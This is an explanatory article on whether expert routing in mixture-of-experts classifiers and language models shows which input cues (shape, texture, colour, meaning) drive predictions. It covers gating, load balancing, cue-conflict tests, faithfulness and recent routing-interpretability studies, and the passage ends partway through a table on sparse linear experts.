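# Can expert specialisation explain which cues a mixture-of-experts classifier uses?

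## What a mixture-of-experts classifier is, and what a cue explanation must show

A mixture-of-experts classifier assigns inputs to classes by combining the outputs of several sub-networks, called experts. Another network, the gate, uses the input to compute a weight for each expert's output. The design goes back to neural-network research around 1990. Today it is best known from large language models, where it saves computation because a model can have many experts but run only a few of them on each input. It is also used in image classifiers, tabular classifiers and multimodal classifiers, which take in several kinds of data at once.

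Explaining a mixture-of-experts classifier's decision through its experts involves several claims. For example, if a photograph of a cat goes mainly to one expert, and that expert seems to respond to outlines, it is natural to conclude that the model recognised the cat by its outline. To separate the claims in that conclusion, we need to know what the gate and the experts compute and how training makes the experts differ.

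### Gate weights and expert outputs

For an input x, expert i produces an output fᵢ(x) and the gate produces a number gᵢ(x), the gate weight. The mixture adds up the weighted outputs:

y(x) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) fᵢ(x)

The term gᵢ(x) fᵢ(x) in this sum is expert i's contribution. Most gates end in a softmax function, which turns arbitrary scores sᵢ into positive weights that sum to one: gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

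In a dense mixture, every expert contributes to the output for every input. Top-k routing runs only the k experts with the highest gate scores and sets the other weights to zero. Pavlitska, Hubschneider and colleagues (2022), in *Sparsely-gated Mixture-of-Expert Layers for CNN Interpretability*, put such layers into image networks. In their example with four experts and k = 2, the gate's weights were 0.44, 0.15, 0.19 and 0.22 before selection. After selection, only the first and fourth experts remained, with weights of 0.67 and 0.33. An expert's weight therefore depends on whether it is measured before or after selection.

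Experts can produce different kinds of output. In the simplest case, each expert produces a score for every class, such as "cat" or "elephant", so its contribution to each class can be read directly. In the image classifiers of Pavlitska and colleagues, each expert is a block of layers inside the network. It outputs a set of feature maps that later layers transform, so its contribution to a class can't be read directly from its output.

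When the experts output classes, the model can mix either their class scores or their class probabilities, and the choice can change the answer. For example, say one expert has a gate weight of 0.3 and scores "cat" 10 points above "elephant", while another has a gate weight of 0.7 and scores "cat" 2 points below "elephant". Mixing scores gives "cat" a lead of 3.0 − 1.4 = 1.6, so the answer is "cat". Mixing probabilities requires converting each expert's scores to probabilities first. The first expert gives "cat" a probability of almost 1 and the second gives it 0.12, so the weighted sum is about 0.38 and the answer is "elephant". When probabilities are mixed, an expert can add at most its gate weight to the probability of a class. Mixing scores has no such limit, so an expert with a small gate weight can still have a large influence.

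The probability version also makes the gate weight easier to interpret, as the probability of selecting that expert for this input. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) relies on this interpretation for a classifier whose experts belong to different model families, such as decision trees and support vector machines. Support vector machines produce margins, so the method first calibrates them into probabilities.

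### How experts come to differ

Nothing in the formula requires the experts to differ. The differences come from training, and Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), showed how much depends on the error that training minimises. Earlier mixtures had compared the target with the blended output. For a training case with target d, expert outputs oᵢ and gate weights pᵢ, the blended error is

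E = ‖d − Σᵢ pᵢ oᵢ‖²

Minimising the error of the blended output makes each expert cancel whatever error the others leave, so when one expert changes, the error facing all the others changes too. If two experts have equal weights and output 3 and −1 for a target of 1, the blend is 1 and the error is zero. Training then has nothing left to fix, although each expert is off by 2. Such solutions tend to use many experts for each case. They also make it hard to explain a prediction by naming one expert, because the output of 3 makes sense only alongside the −1.

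Jacobs and colleagues proposed to score each expert separately:

E = Σᵢ pᵢ ‖d − oᵢ‖²

Every expert must now produce the whole answer by itself, and in the example the error rises from 0 to 4. The gate shifts weight towards experts whose error is below the weighted average and away from those whose error is above it. An expert that is slightly better on a group of cases gets more weight on them and learns more from them, so its advantage grows. The experts therefore compete, and the system tends to use a single expert for each case.

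For their simulations they used a logarithmic variant that worked better:

E = −log Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−½‖d − oᵢ‖²)

The logarithmic error takes into account how well an expert fits a case relative to the others. Suppose two equally weighted experts miss the target by squared distances of 2 and 6. Under the plain separate error, the worse expert gets the larger correction because it missed by more. Under the logarithmic error, the better expert has 88 per cent of the responsibility for the case and gets a correction about four times as large. This makes the experts specialise faster early in training, when the gate does not yet favour any expert.

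Whether a classifier's experts cooperate or compete depends largely on whether the model mixes their scores or their probabilities. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class. If the model mixes scores, this loss depends on the experts only through their weighted sum, so every expert gets the same error signal, scaled by its gate weight. This is the cooperative regime of the blended error. If the model mixes probabilities, the experts compete, because each learns from its own error, scaled by its share of the model's probability for the correct class. That share is the expert's gate weight times the probability it gave the correct class, divided by the sum of these products over all experts. Expert layers inside a deep network are closer to the cooperative case, though top-k routing adds some competition, since an expert outside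 the top k gets no training signal through its output from that input.

The small 1991 experiment tested whether a mixture could tell four vowels apart from two numbers per utterance, the first and second formants (resonant frequencies of the vocal tract). The utterances came from 75 speakers, and the vowels form two overlapping pairs. Each expert could separate vowels only by a straight line in the plane of the two formants. Mixtures of four or eight such experts correctly classified 90 per cent of the utterances from 25 speakers not used in training. Ordinary networks with about as many parameters did equally well but needed about twice as many passes through the data, averaging 2,209 and 2,435 against 1,124 and 1,083 for the mixtures. An informal rerun, cybertronai's *Vowel discrimination via adaptive mixtures of local experts*, found a similar division, into front and back vowels, but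 did not reproduce the faster training.

At the start of training, the gate weighted all experts equally, and every expert moved towards the same compromise line. Then small differences broke the symmetry. In one run with eight experts, one expert separated the first pair of vowels, and two others separated the second pair, approximating a slightly curved boundary with two straight pieces. The other five had gate weights of effectively zero. In every run, only two or three experts stayed in use.

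The gate's input also affects how cases are divided among the experts. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton (1991) used ten vowels and varied the gate's input. When the gate and experts both received only the formants, the mixture grouped the vowels roughly by tongue position, and one expert always handled the four front vowels. When the gate received the speaker's identity instead, the cases were divided by speaker. In a typical result, the gate ranked one expert first for 84 per cent of the men and another first for 87 per cent of the children, while the women were divided among several experts. The experts still received only the formants, so even the expert used for most of the children had no input that identified a speaker as a child. By design, the gate assigned cases using speaker identity, while the experts classified them using formants.

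### Expert collapse and load balancing

In the four-vowel task the idle experts did no harm, since two or three lines were enough. In larger models idle experts waste capacity, a problem researchers call expert collapse or routing collapse. *Robust Experts* (2025), a study of image classifiers, traces the start of collapse to random starting weights and random batches, which give the experts unequal gate weights before the first training step. The favoured experts then receive larger training signals, improve faster and attract still more weight. Pavlitska and colleagues count an expert as dead when it averages less than 1 per cent of the gate weight over the test set.

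A model can lose most of its experts with little change in accuracy. In their tests on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, one way of curbing overused experts left an average of only 2 to 3.7 of ten experts alive, depending on the layer's position in the network. Those models classified 72.1 to 73.1 per cent of images correctly. Models in which all ten experts survived under a balancing penalty called importance loss scored 71.5 to 72.8 per cent, and the same network without experts scored 72.6 per cent. When k = 2 and only two experts are alive, the gate makes practically the same choice for every image, so its choice explains nothing about any particular image.

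Load balancing is the standard remedy: a training penalty or constraint that spreads inputs across experts. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, gives the classic penalty as

L = α N Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ the fraction of inputs that expert i receives, Pᵢ its average gate probability, and α the strength of the penalty. When each input goes to one expert, the penalty equals α if all experts receive equal shares of the inputs, and αN if one expert receives every input with gate probability 1. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes another method, which replaces the penalty with a bias added to each expert's gate score before top-k selection. Training raises the bias of underused experts and lowers that of overused ones.

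Balancing prevents collapse and keeps the load even across the hardware that runs the experts, but these two purposes can conflict. As the review points out, a model may need an uneven division of labour where the hardware needs an even one. In *Structure Aware Neural Architecture Search for Mixture of Experts* (2026), the correct division of the data was 19 to 11, and the penalty was kept weak because a strong one would have pushed the gate away from that division. *Input Domain Aware MoE* (2025) describes the same conflict during training, when inputs near a boundary between experts keep switching sides because the task and the penalty push in opposite directions. On the other hand, Pavlitska and colleagues saw clearer specialisation with balancing penalties than with the hard limits that let experts die. Some balancing is probably necessary for experts to specialise at all. But it makes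 any trained gate harder to interpret, because an expert may receive a group of images either because the group suits it or because the penalty moved the group there to even out the numbers.

### Cues, and a cat with an elephant's skin

A cue is a property of the input that one can change separately and that could help identify the class. Outline, texture and colour are cues, and so is a whole modality, such as the text that accompanies a picture. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, reserve "cue" for properties of objects and "feature" for what a network has learned. This distinction is useful here because an expert contains any number of features, and the open question is which cues those features depend on.

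The definition requires that one can change a cue separately because the cues agree in ordinary photographs. Cats have both cat outlines and cat fur, so a correct answer does not show which of the two the model used. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images in which several cues, including colour and shape, each predicted the class perfectly. They then tested the networks on mismatched images, in which colour indicated one class and shape another. With L classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100 per cent when the experimenter labels the full set of combinations by colour, and 1/L when the labels follow any other cue. All three kinds of network they trained on simple drawn shapes relied much more on colour than on the other cues.

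In their results on photographs of faces, age, gender and ethnicity together did not account for the networks' perfect scores on matched images, probably because the networks also used a cue that nobody had labelled. A cue test can miss such a cue because it only compares those its designers chose to vary. The cues a network uses can also change with training. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that networks came to rely on texture when it predicted the class well early in training, and that later fine-tuning on images where texture was a reliable shortcut could quickly restore that reliance.

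Geirhos and colleagues produced 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflict, such as one with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. For that image, ResNet-50, a standard image network, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64 per cent, and its top three answers included no kind of cat. Among decisions that matched either the shape or the texture, people classified by shape 96 per cent of the time, while the four networks tested, all from 2016 or earlier, classified by texture 57 to 83 per cent of the time.

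Suppose a mixture of three experts classifies this image by mixing the experts' class scores. The numbers are invented and are used again in later sections.

| Expert | Gate weight | Cat-minus-elephant margin | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape expert A | 0.32 | +2 | +0.64 |
| Shape expert B | 0.28 | +2 | +0.56 |
| Texture expert | 0.40 | −1 | −0.40 |
| Total | 1.00 | | +0.80 |

The total is positive, so the classifier answers "cat". But the texture expert has the largest gate weight, so anyone who explained the prediction by the expert with the most weight would name the only one of the three that lowered the total.

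### Three questions in one explanation

"The shape experts recognised the cat by its outline" sounds like one statement. It answers three questions:

- Which inputs reach the expert?
- Which cue does the expert read?
- Did that change this prediction?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Pavlitska and colleagues report an expert to which the gate gave its highest weights for poppies, oranges, roses, tulips and sunflowers. This shows which inputs reach the expert, but not which cue it uses. Every class except oranges is a flower, but warm colours would fit the whole group about as well. To identify the cue, one has to vary the images and observe how the expert's output changes. *Beyond Routing* (2026) moves from studying the gate to studying the experts themselves in vision models. The sections on gate weights and on deep experts show that the answers to these questions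 do differ in trained models.

The expert names in the cat example assume an answer to the question about cues. In a real model, an expert would need to pass a test with conflicting cues before we could call it a "shape expert". The example also only partly answers the question about this prediction. The table shows what each expert added to the total, which is exact for a mixture of scores. It doesn't show what the model would have answered without one of the experts, because that depends on what happens to the missing expert's weight. The section on removing experts covers this.

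### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it names what actually determined the prediction. The idea comes from work on language systems. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing account of the reasons, and assumes the account describes how the model reached its prediction.

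People recognise objects by shape, so they are especially likely to accept an explanation such as "it saw the outline of a cat", even if the outline played no part in the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgements of an explanation's quality. They also advise against trusting a model because its builders call it inherently interpretable, a claim they think still needs proof. Researchers often make that claim about mixtures of experts. Pavlitska and colleagues base it on class groups such as the flowers. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* is more careful about what it has measured: how transparent the expert families are, the gate probabilities, how often each expert is used, and plots of the decision boundaries. These are useful, but none of them tests how changing a cue or an expert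 affects a prediction.

Such a test can use the principle, from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. If the outline determined the answer in the cat example, the classifier should still answer "cat" when ordinary fur replaces the elephant skin, and its answer should change when an elephant's outline replaces the cat's. An explanation that gets these predictions wrong fails the test, even if it sounds sensible.

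Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the model, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that the two will always differ on some input, and they ask instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs. Faithfulness also cannot be measured directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls it an open validation problem, because every test is a proxy with its own assumptions and different proxies can give different results. For a model built from separate experts, the obvious proxy is ablation, which means removing or replacing a part and measuring how the output changes. Its main assumption is that the altered model's behaviour is still evidence about the original model.

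## What the gate's weights reveal

The gate is the easiest part of a mixture to inspect, since it produces one number per expert for every input. Most claims that an expert handles flowers, animals or large objects rest on these numbers. The numbers show which inputs reach an expert. How much they also reveal about cues depends on what information the gate receives and how researchers inspect it.

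### Class averages, top inputs and plots

The most common way to inspect the gate is to average an expert's weight over all test images of each class and list the classes with the highest averages. Different patterns of weights can produce the same average. An expert with a mean weight of 0.4 for oranges may get 0.4 on every picture of an orange, or 1 on two pictures in five and 0 on the rest. In the second case, something other than the class determines the weight. The average for a class is also informative only relative to the expert's average over all classes, because the expert may get 0.4 for every class.

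Looking at the inputs with the highest gate weights can reveal a shared property that has no class label, such as a white background. But these inputs are only the extremes of what an expert handles, so they can mislead. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) measured how much they mislead in gpt-oss-20b, an open language model with 32 experts per layer. One language model described each expert from the passages with the highest gate scores, and another used the description to predict which new passages would reach that expert. The descriptions were too broad. The second model found 81 per cent of the passages that reached the expert, but only 30 per cent of the passages it selected did so, compared with 15 per cent from guessing.

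Researchers also plot each image's gate scores as a point, often with t-SNE, a method that maps points with many coordinates to two dimensions so that near neighbours stay near. If images of similar colour lie together, colour is associated with gate scores in that dataset. The plot doesn't show whether changing only an image's colour would change its gate scores.

### The direction that separates two experts

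A linear gate allows a more exact analysis. Let z be the vector of features that reaches the gate. Expert i has a gate vector wᵢ and a constant bᵢ, and its score is sᵢ = wᵢ·z + bᵢ. After the softmax, the ratio of two experts' weights depends only on the difference between their scores:

log(gᵢ / gⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·z + (bᵢ − bⱼ)

The ratio of expert i's weight to expert j's therefore depends only on z's component along the vector wᵢ − wⱼ, and rises as that component increases.

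A single gate vector means little without the others. Suppose z has two features, brightness and warmth of colour. Expert A has the gate vector (3, 1), expert B has (3, −1), and their constants are equal. The difference between the vectors is (0, 2), so brightness cancels and only warmth affects how the gate divides the weight. A's vector alone would wrongly suggest that A gets the bright images. For an image with a warmth of 0.5, A gets 73 per cent of the weight whether the brightness is 1 or 10. With more than two experts, each pair has its own difference vector, and under top-k routing an expert runs only if it scores higher than enough of the others.

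Linear gates are common in image classifiers, and there is little reason to replace them. *Mixture of Experts for Image Classification* (Videau, Leite and colleagues, 2024) compared a linear gate with two more elaborate designs in three networks, and the linear gate scored slightly higher on the standard ImageNet test in all three. The simpler of the two gates in the image networks of Pavlitska and colleagues averages each feature map over the whole image and then applies one linear layer. Applying the layer at each location and then averaging would give the same result, so an expert's score is the average of its scores at each location. One can therefore map exactly which parts of the image moved weight from one expert to another.

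The meaning of the direction is harder to establish. If the features are patient data such as age and blood pressure, the direction can be interpreted directly. In a deep network, z is the output of earlier layers, and a direction in it may correspond to any mixture of outline, texture and colour. A gate vector also does not describe what the expert can do. *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that a standard gate reduces each expert to a single dot product, receives no direct signal about the expert's abilities and improves only by trial and error.

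### Gate weight and share of the prediction

The gate weights do not take account of what the experts answered. For a mixture of probabilities, we can correct this once we know the predicted class. If gᵢ is again the probability of choosing expert i, and p(c|i,x) is the probability that this expert gives to class c for input x, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the choice fell on expert i, given that the answer was c:

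hᵢ = gᵢ p(c|i,x) / Σⱼ gⱼ p(c|j,x)

This is also the fraction of the mixture's probability for c that came from expert i. When calculated for the correct class instead of the predicted one, this fraction determines how much the expert learns from a training case.

A mixture might have two experts with gate weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the first gives the predicted class a probability of 0.4 and the second gives it 0.9, the weighted probabilities are 0.24 and 0.36. These add up to 0.60, so the experts' shares of the total are 0.4 and 0.6. The expert with the larger gate weight contributes less to the class's probability. In general, an expert's share exceeds its gate weight whenever it gives the class a higher probability than the whole mixture does.

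If there are only two classes, the experts' shares for the rejected class are 0.9 and 0.1. The mixture gives the two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Weighted by these probabilities, the first expert's shares average 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.6, which is its gate weight. So the gate weight is an average over the answers the model might have given, and it can be far from the expert's share for the answer the model did give.

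An expert that gives all classes the same probability still gets a share, although it did nothing to favour the answer. Contributions to a mixture of scores can't be treated as shares, because they can be negative, as the texture expert's was in the cat example. The formula also fails for experts inside a deep network. Putting all the weight on one expert still produces a class probability, but the probabilities found this way do not generally add up to the full model's answer, because later layers transform the experts' combined output.

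### Colour groups and class groups on CIFAR-100

Pavlitska and colleagues used average gate weights for each class and t-SNE plots to study versions of ResNet-18, a small image network, trained on CIFAR-100. They replaced one block of the network with a layer of four experts, two of them active for each image, and tried this at four positions from early to late in the network. The table lists the classes with the highest average weights in the models trained with importance loss, a soft balancing penalty. The two columns describe separately trained models, so an expert's number in one column is unrelated to the same number in the other.

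| Expert | Gate at the first position | Gate at the fourth position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | orange 0.71, rose 0.64, apple 0.59 | mountain 0.86, dolphin 0.86, shark 0.80 |
| 2 | caterpillar 0.40, forest 0.38, mushroom 0.34 | leopard 0.78, forest 0.75, porcupine 0.72 |
| 3 | chair 0.59, cockroach 0.55, tank 0.46 | poppy 0.80, orange 0.79, rose 0.76 |
| 4 | dolphin 0.78, shark 0.68, mountain 0.66 | chair 0.85, cockroach 0.85, telephone 0.65 |

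In the plots, the gate at the first position grouped images by dominant colour. This is unsurprising, because only one 3×3 convolution comes before that gate and the gate averages the result over the whole image, so hardly any information about an object's outline can reach it. At the fourth position, the colour groups had faded and the top classes had higher weights. Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that late gates rely on higher-level features, and they describe recurring groups of flowers, sea animals, trees and furniture.

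The class lists by themselves are weak evidence for this conclusion, because the lists for the two positions are so similar. The early gate, which sorts by colour, already puts dolphins with sharks and oranges with roses, so such a list can't show whether a gate sorts by colour or by kind of object. At the fourth position, mountains have the same average as dolphins, and chairs the same as cockroaches. Blue tones and plain backgrounds might explain these pairs better than meaning does. Colour does fade in the plots, which suggests that the later gate also uses another cue. Identifying that cue would require recolouring the dolphins and checking whether their gate weights change.

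Pavlitska and colleagues also compared the gate's weights with each expert's accuracy on each class. They measured accuracy with forced routing, which sends every input through one chosen expert regardless of the gate. In the fourth-position model trained with importance loss, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the average gate weight. In a model trained with a hard constraint, which switched off overused experts for a whole batch, the correlation was 0.58. The experts in that model had more similar abilities, so there was less benefit in relying on any one of them for a class.

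A correlation of 0.87 makes the gate weight a good guide to which expert does best on a class, but it does not show which cue makes that expert good at it. The correlation would arise even if the gate's initial weights were accidental, because experts improve on the classes they receive. The gate's weighting was also imperfect, since the best single expert did better than the full model on 27 of the 100 classes.

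The model with the clearer division of labour (a correlation of 0.87) was slightly less accurate. It classified 71.95 per cent of images correctly, compared with 73.10 per cent for the model with a correlation of 0.58 and 72.62 per cent for the network without experts. These are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of 0.25 to 0.39 percentage points.

### Object size on COCO and image patches on ImageNet

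Pavlitska and colleagues ran a similar experiment on object detection, in which a model must locate and name the objects in a photograph. They used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and RetinaNet, which detects small objects on fine feature maps and large ones on coarse maps. They gave RetinaNet four experts for drawing boxes and four for naming objects. With one soft penalty, one of the naming experts received 90 per cent of the weight on the coarsest of the five maps and almost none on the two finest. The researchers conclude that experts specialise in objects of particular sizes.

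The detector's design explains much of this result. The gate computes its weights separately for each map, and the map largely determines the size of the objects on it. The gate may therefore respond to any difference between the maps, and according to the paper, it selects experts mainly by map. To test whether size itself matters, one could enlarge an object step by step and record when the weights change.

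Performance dropped more than on CIFAR-100. Models with experts trained from scratch reached a mean average precision, the usual score for detectors, of 33.4 to 33.7 per cent, against 35.0 for the original. Starting the experts from the original detector's weights removed this drop and brought the best models to 35.1, but it also made the division between experts less clear. The largest share on the coarsest map for the naming experts was then 55 per cent.

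Videau and colleagues inspected gates in classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Their gates assign each patch of an image to experts separately, so the natural display is a map that colours each patch by its top expert. In a vision transformer with eight experts per layer, the first three expert layers used their experts about equally for all classes. In the last three, some experts handled mostly animals and others mostly objects. With more experts per layer, experts still aligned with classes, but many handled several scattered classes, and the researchers found their roles hard to define.

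In their convolutional network, some experts mainly received patches from the borders of the image and others mainly received patches from the centre. An expert for borders could look like an expert for backgrounds, since photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. Patch routing also makes it harder to identify the expert responsible for a prediction. On average, an image used seven of the eight experts in the transformer and six in the convolutional network.

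### Routing and hidden states in language models

Most of the recent argument about what gates respond to concerns language models, in which a gate at each of many layers assigns each token (a word or part of a word) to experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the fact that the usual gate is linear. If a layer represents two tokens by the vectors z and z′ (their hidden states), and W is the matrix of gate vectors, the tokens' gate scores differ by W(z − z′). The size of this difference is at most the size of z − z′ times a constant that depends on W, so tokens with similar hidden states must get similar gate scores. The paper proves a tighter version of this bound, which concentrates on the directions in which real data vary most, and confirms the pattern in five trained models.

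On this account, the division of labour comes from how earlier layers arrange the inputs, and the gate only divides up that arrangement. The paper calls similarity of hidden states necessary and sufficient for similar expert use. Its plots support only sufficiency, since tokens with very different hidden states sometimes had similar gate scores. This happens because the difference directions for N experts span at most N − 1 dimensions, and a change in the hidden state at right angles to all of them leaves every gate weight unchanged. A cue can therefore be present in the hidden state, where every expert can use it, without affecting the gate.

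Load balancing can train the gate to ignore what hidden states have in common. If all hidden states share a component, it pushes every token towards the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick show, for a simplified case, that a balancing penalty trains the gate to give this component the same score for every expert, so that it no longer affects routing. They found that the gates in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with such a penalty, suppress the shared component. They found no sign of this in a model balanced without a penalty.

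They also tested whether expert use follows the content of a text. They took solutions by 60 language models to 30 competition mathematics problems and ran them through each of three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they recorded the most-used experts that together accounted for 80 per cent of the routing. They measured the overlap between two solutions as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. Solutions to the same problem by different models overlapped by about 60 per cent, and solutions to different problems by the same model overlapped by roughly as much. Two attempts at the same problem by the same model overlapped considerably more. The model that wrote a solution therefore affected routing about as much as the problem did, but a person naming the experts would probably have looked only at the mathematics.

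In late layers, the link between expert choice and content could disappear. When gpt-oss-20b processed an exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon, its later layers used nearly the same experts for both. The choice of experts differed only as the model generated its answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that late hidden states may represent the upcoming output more than the preceding text.

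A similar effect would matter for image classifiers, because their late gates group classes most clearly. If the features at those gates already largely determine the predicted class, the gate will send cats to one expert even when earlier layers recognised them entirely by their fur. The grouping then results from the recognition and doesn't show which cue the classifier used.

Finding that cue requires looking at earlier layers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, divide a gate's input into the parts that earlier layers supplied. This suits a linear gate because each transformer layer adds its output to a running total, and the gate's score for the total is the sum of its scores for the parts, apart from a rescaling step. In four language models, the outputs of earlier expert layers usually contributed more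 to routing decisions than the outputs of attention layers, which carry information between tokens. Some components influenced the gates of many later layers. So an input often reaches a late expert partly because of what earlier experts did to it.

### Mixed subjects and standing committees

Even when routing follows content, the inputs sent to an expert may not share a subject that can be named. Lasy and colleagues propose that an expert serves a union of narrow, unrelated topics. To test this, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a hidden state as a few active features from a large dictionary, each ideally with one meaning. They took the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had one coherent subject, all 20 should fall into one cluster, whereas random assignment would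 spread them over about 16.6. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of a smaller model, OLMoE. One expert responded both to instructions in the programming languages C and C++ and to herbs and spices.

The result depends on how fine the clusters are. A broad subject such as medicine might reasonably occupy several of the 50 clusters, so predicting a single cluster is a strict test of the idea that experts have subjects. Still, 11 is far more than one, and there are two reasons to expect experts to mix subjects. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference. Also, a balancing penalty computed over a small batch, which may contain only a few subjects, forces the gate to spread each subject over many experts.

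Descriptions built from these features predicted routing better than lists of frequent tokens did. In gpt-oss-20b, the descriptions reached an F1 score of 0.49, against 0.30 for the token lists. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, and always predicting "yes" would have scored 0.26. Even the feature-based descriptions therefore leave much of the routing unexplained.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, go further and argue that the gate gives much of its weight to the same few experts whatever the subject. They ran three language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine areas from mathematics to law. The overlap between two areas' sets of top experts averaged about 0.87. In each layer they identified a "standing committee" of up to five experts that ranked high in nearly all areas. In one late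 layer, four of the 64 experts received 70.5 per cent of the gate weight. Words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" tended to go to committee members, while technical terms went to various other experts.

Part of this agreement probably comes from the measurement. Wang, Xu and colleagues record the gate weights at the last token of each question unless they state otherwise, and in a multiple-choice test that token is likely to be part of a format shared by all subjects. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick raise a related objection, that committees may reflect syntax common to the test questions. Wang, Xu and colleagues also only observed the routing. They did not remove committee members to see whether the answers got worse, and routing statistics can be poor predictors of such effects, as the section on removing experts describes. Their study does show that a high gate weight for legal questions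 is not evidence of a legal expert until one has checked the other subjects.

### Evidence that meaning affects routing

Other researchers do find that gates respond to meaning. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, compared pairs of sentences that use the same word, such as "carry", in the same or different senses. They also compared versions of a sentence with one word replaced, changing "glorious" to "splendid" in one version and to "notable" in another. They counted how many experts each pair shared, correcting for the overlap expected by chance. In all six models, the overlap was higher when the meaning stayed the same, and the difference was greatest in the middle layers.

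The differences were statistically clear but small, a few hundredths on a scale where chance is 0 and identical routing is 1. The prompts also asked the model to define the word, which may have made its meaning more prominent than in ordinary text. Still, this is better evidence about which cues the gate uses than any average over subjects, because the comparison controls for the word in one test and the sentence in the other.

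*What Gets Activated* (2026) offers partial support. It separates "domain experts", which respond to specialised words such as "treaty" and "revolution", from "driver experts", which respond more often to function words and to question words such as "what" and "how". This resembles the division between committee and periphery, but the specialists have a larger role. Lasy and colleagues respond to this kind of evidence by distinguishing participation from exclusivity. An expert that is active on most Spanish text takes part in processing Spanish, but Spanish may be a small fraction of the text it handles.

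The two sides disagree more about what to call the experts than about the measurements. If the hidden states in middle layers represent word senses, a linear gate will respond to word senses, as both the geometric account and Olson's results imply. It does not follow that any one expert specialises in a particular sense or subject. The evidence favours the more cautious reading that meaning has a modest influence on routing and most experts have no single subject.

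### From the gate to the cue

The method of Olson and colleagues can also be applied to image classifiers, by changing a single cue, keeping the rest of the image the same and recording the gate weights. If replacing the elephant skin in the cat image with ordinary fur changes the weights, the gate responds to texture in that image. If the weights stay the same, that change of texture had no effect on routing for that image. Averages over ordinary photographs cannot show this, because the cues agree in them.

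Such a test identifies the cue the gate responds to, but the expert may respond to a different one. In the vowel experiment with speaker identity, the gate divided the cases by speaker, while the experts received only the formants. In deep networks, the gate and expert receive the same features but need not use the same ones. The section on deep experts describes a vision study in which they use different features.

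The same expert can also process different inputs differently. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compared which neurons inside an expert were most important for texts from different domains. If the domain changed only how much the expert was used, the sets of neurons would be nested, and their expected overlap could be calculated. The actual overlap was well below that figure in all 24 configurations tested. An expert may therefore perform partly different computations on two inputs even when its gate weight is the same for both.

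A cue can also decide the prediction when no expert uses it. Suppose that, for every image, one expert gives "orange" a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.1. If the gate gives the first expert a weight of 0.9 for warm colours and 0.1 for cold ones, recolouring a picture from warm to cold lowers the mixture's probability of "orange" from 0.73 to 0.17. The prediction depends entirely on colour, and only through the gate. An experimenter could detect this by recolouring the picture while holding the gate weights at their original values, because the prediction would then not change.

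## Reading the weights of simple experts

Recolouring a picture can show whether a mixture uses colour, but if the experts are simple enough, reading their coefficients seems more direct. A linear expert computes fᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x + cᵢ, so adding one unit to a feature changes the expert's output by that feature's weight, whatever the other features are. A shallow decision tree is also easy to follow, because a person can trace any input through two or three yes-or-no questions. Reading experts this way requires no experiments and no second model that approximates the first. Explaining a mixture by its experts is most convincing when the experts can be read like this, and several research groups have designed models for this purpose.

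### Linear experts with a few features each

In *Effective and Interpretable Outcome Prediction by Training Sparse Mixtures of Linear Experts*, Folino, Pontieri and Sabatino (2024) built a mixture that predicts how an unfinished process will end, for example whether a hospital patient will leave with the most common type of discharge. The gate and the experts are all logistic regressions, and only the expert with the highest gate weight makes the prediction. The gate and experts are first trained together on every feature, then the gate is trained alone while the experts stay fixed. Finally, a pruning step keeps the k features with the largest weights in the gate and in each expert and sets the rest to zero, so each expert can keep a different set of features.

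They tested mixtures of six experts on seven datasets from two hospital logs. They measured AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table shows their reported scores, averaged over the seven datasets.

| Model | Mean AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Six experts, 2 features each | 0.72 |
| Six experts, 4 features each | 0.76 |
| Six experts, 6 features each | 0.80 |
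| Six experts, 8 features each | 0.82 |
| Six experts, all features | 0.77 |
| Single logistic regression, all features | 0.78 |
| FOX, a system of fuzzy if-then rules | 0.82 |

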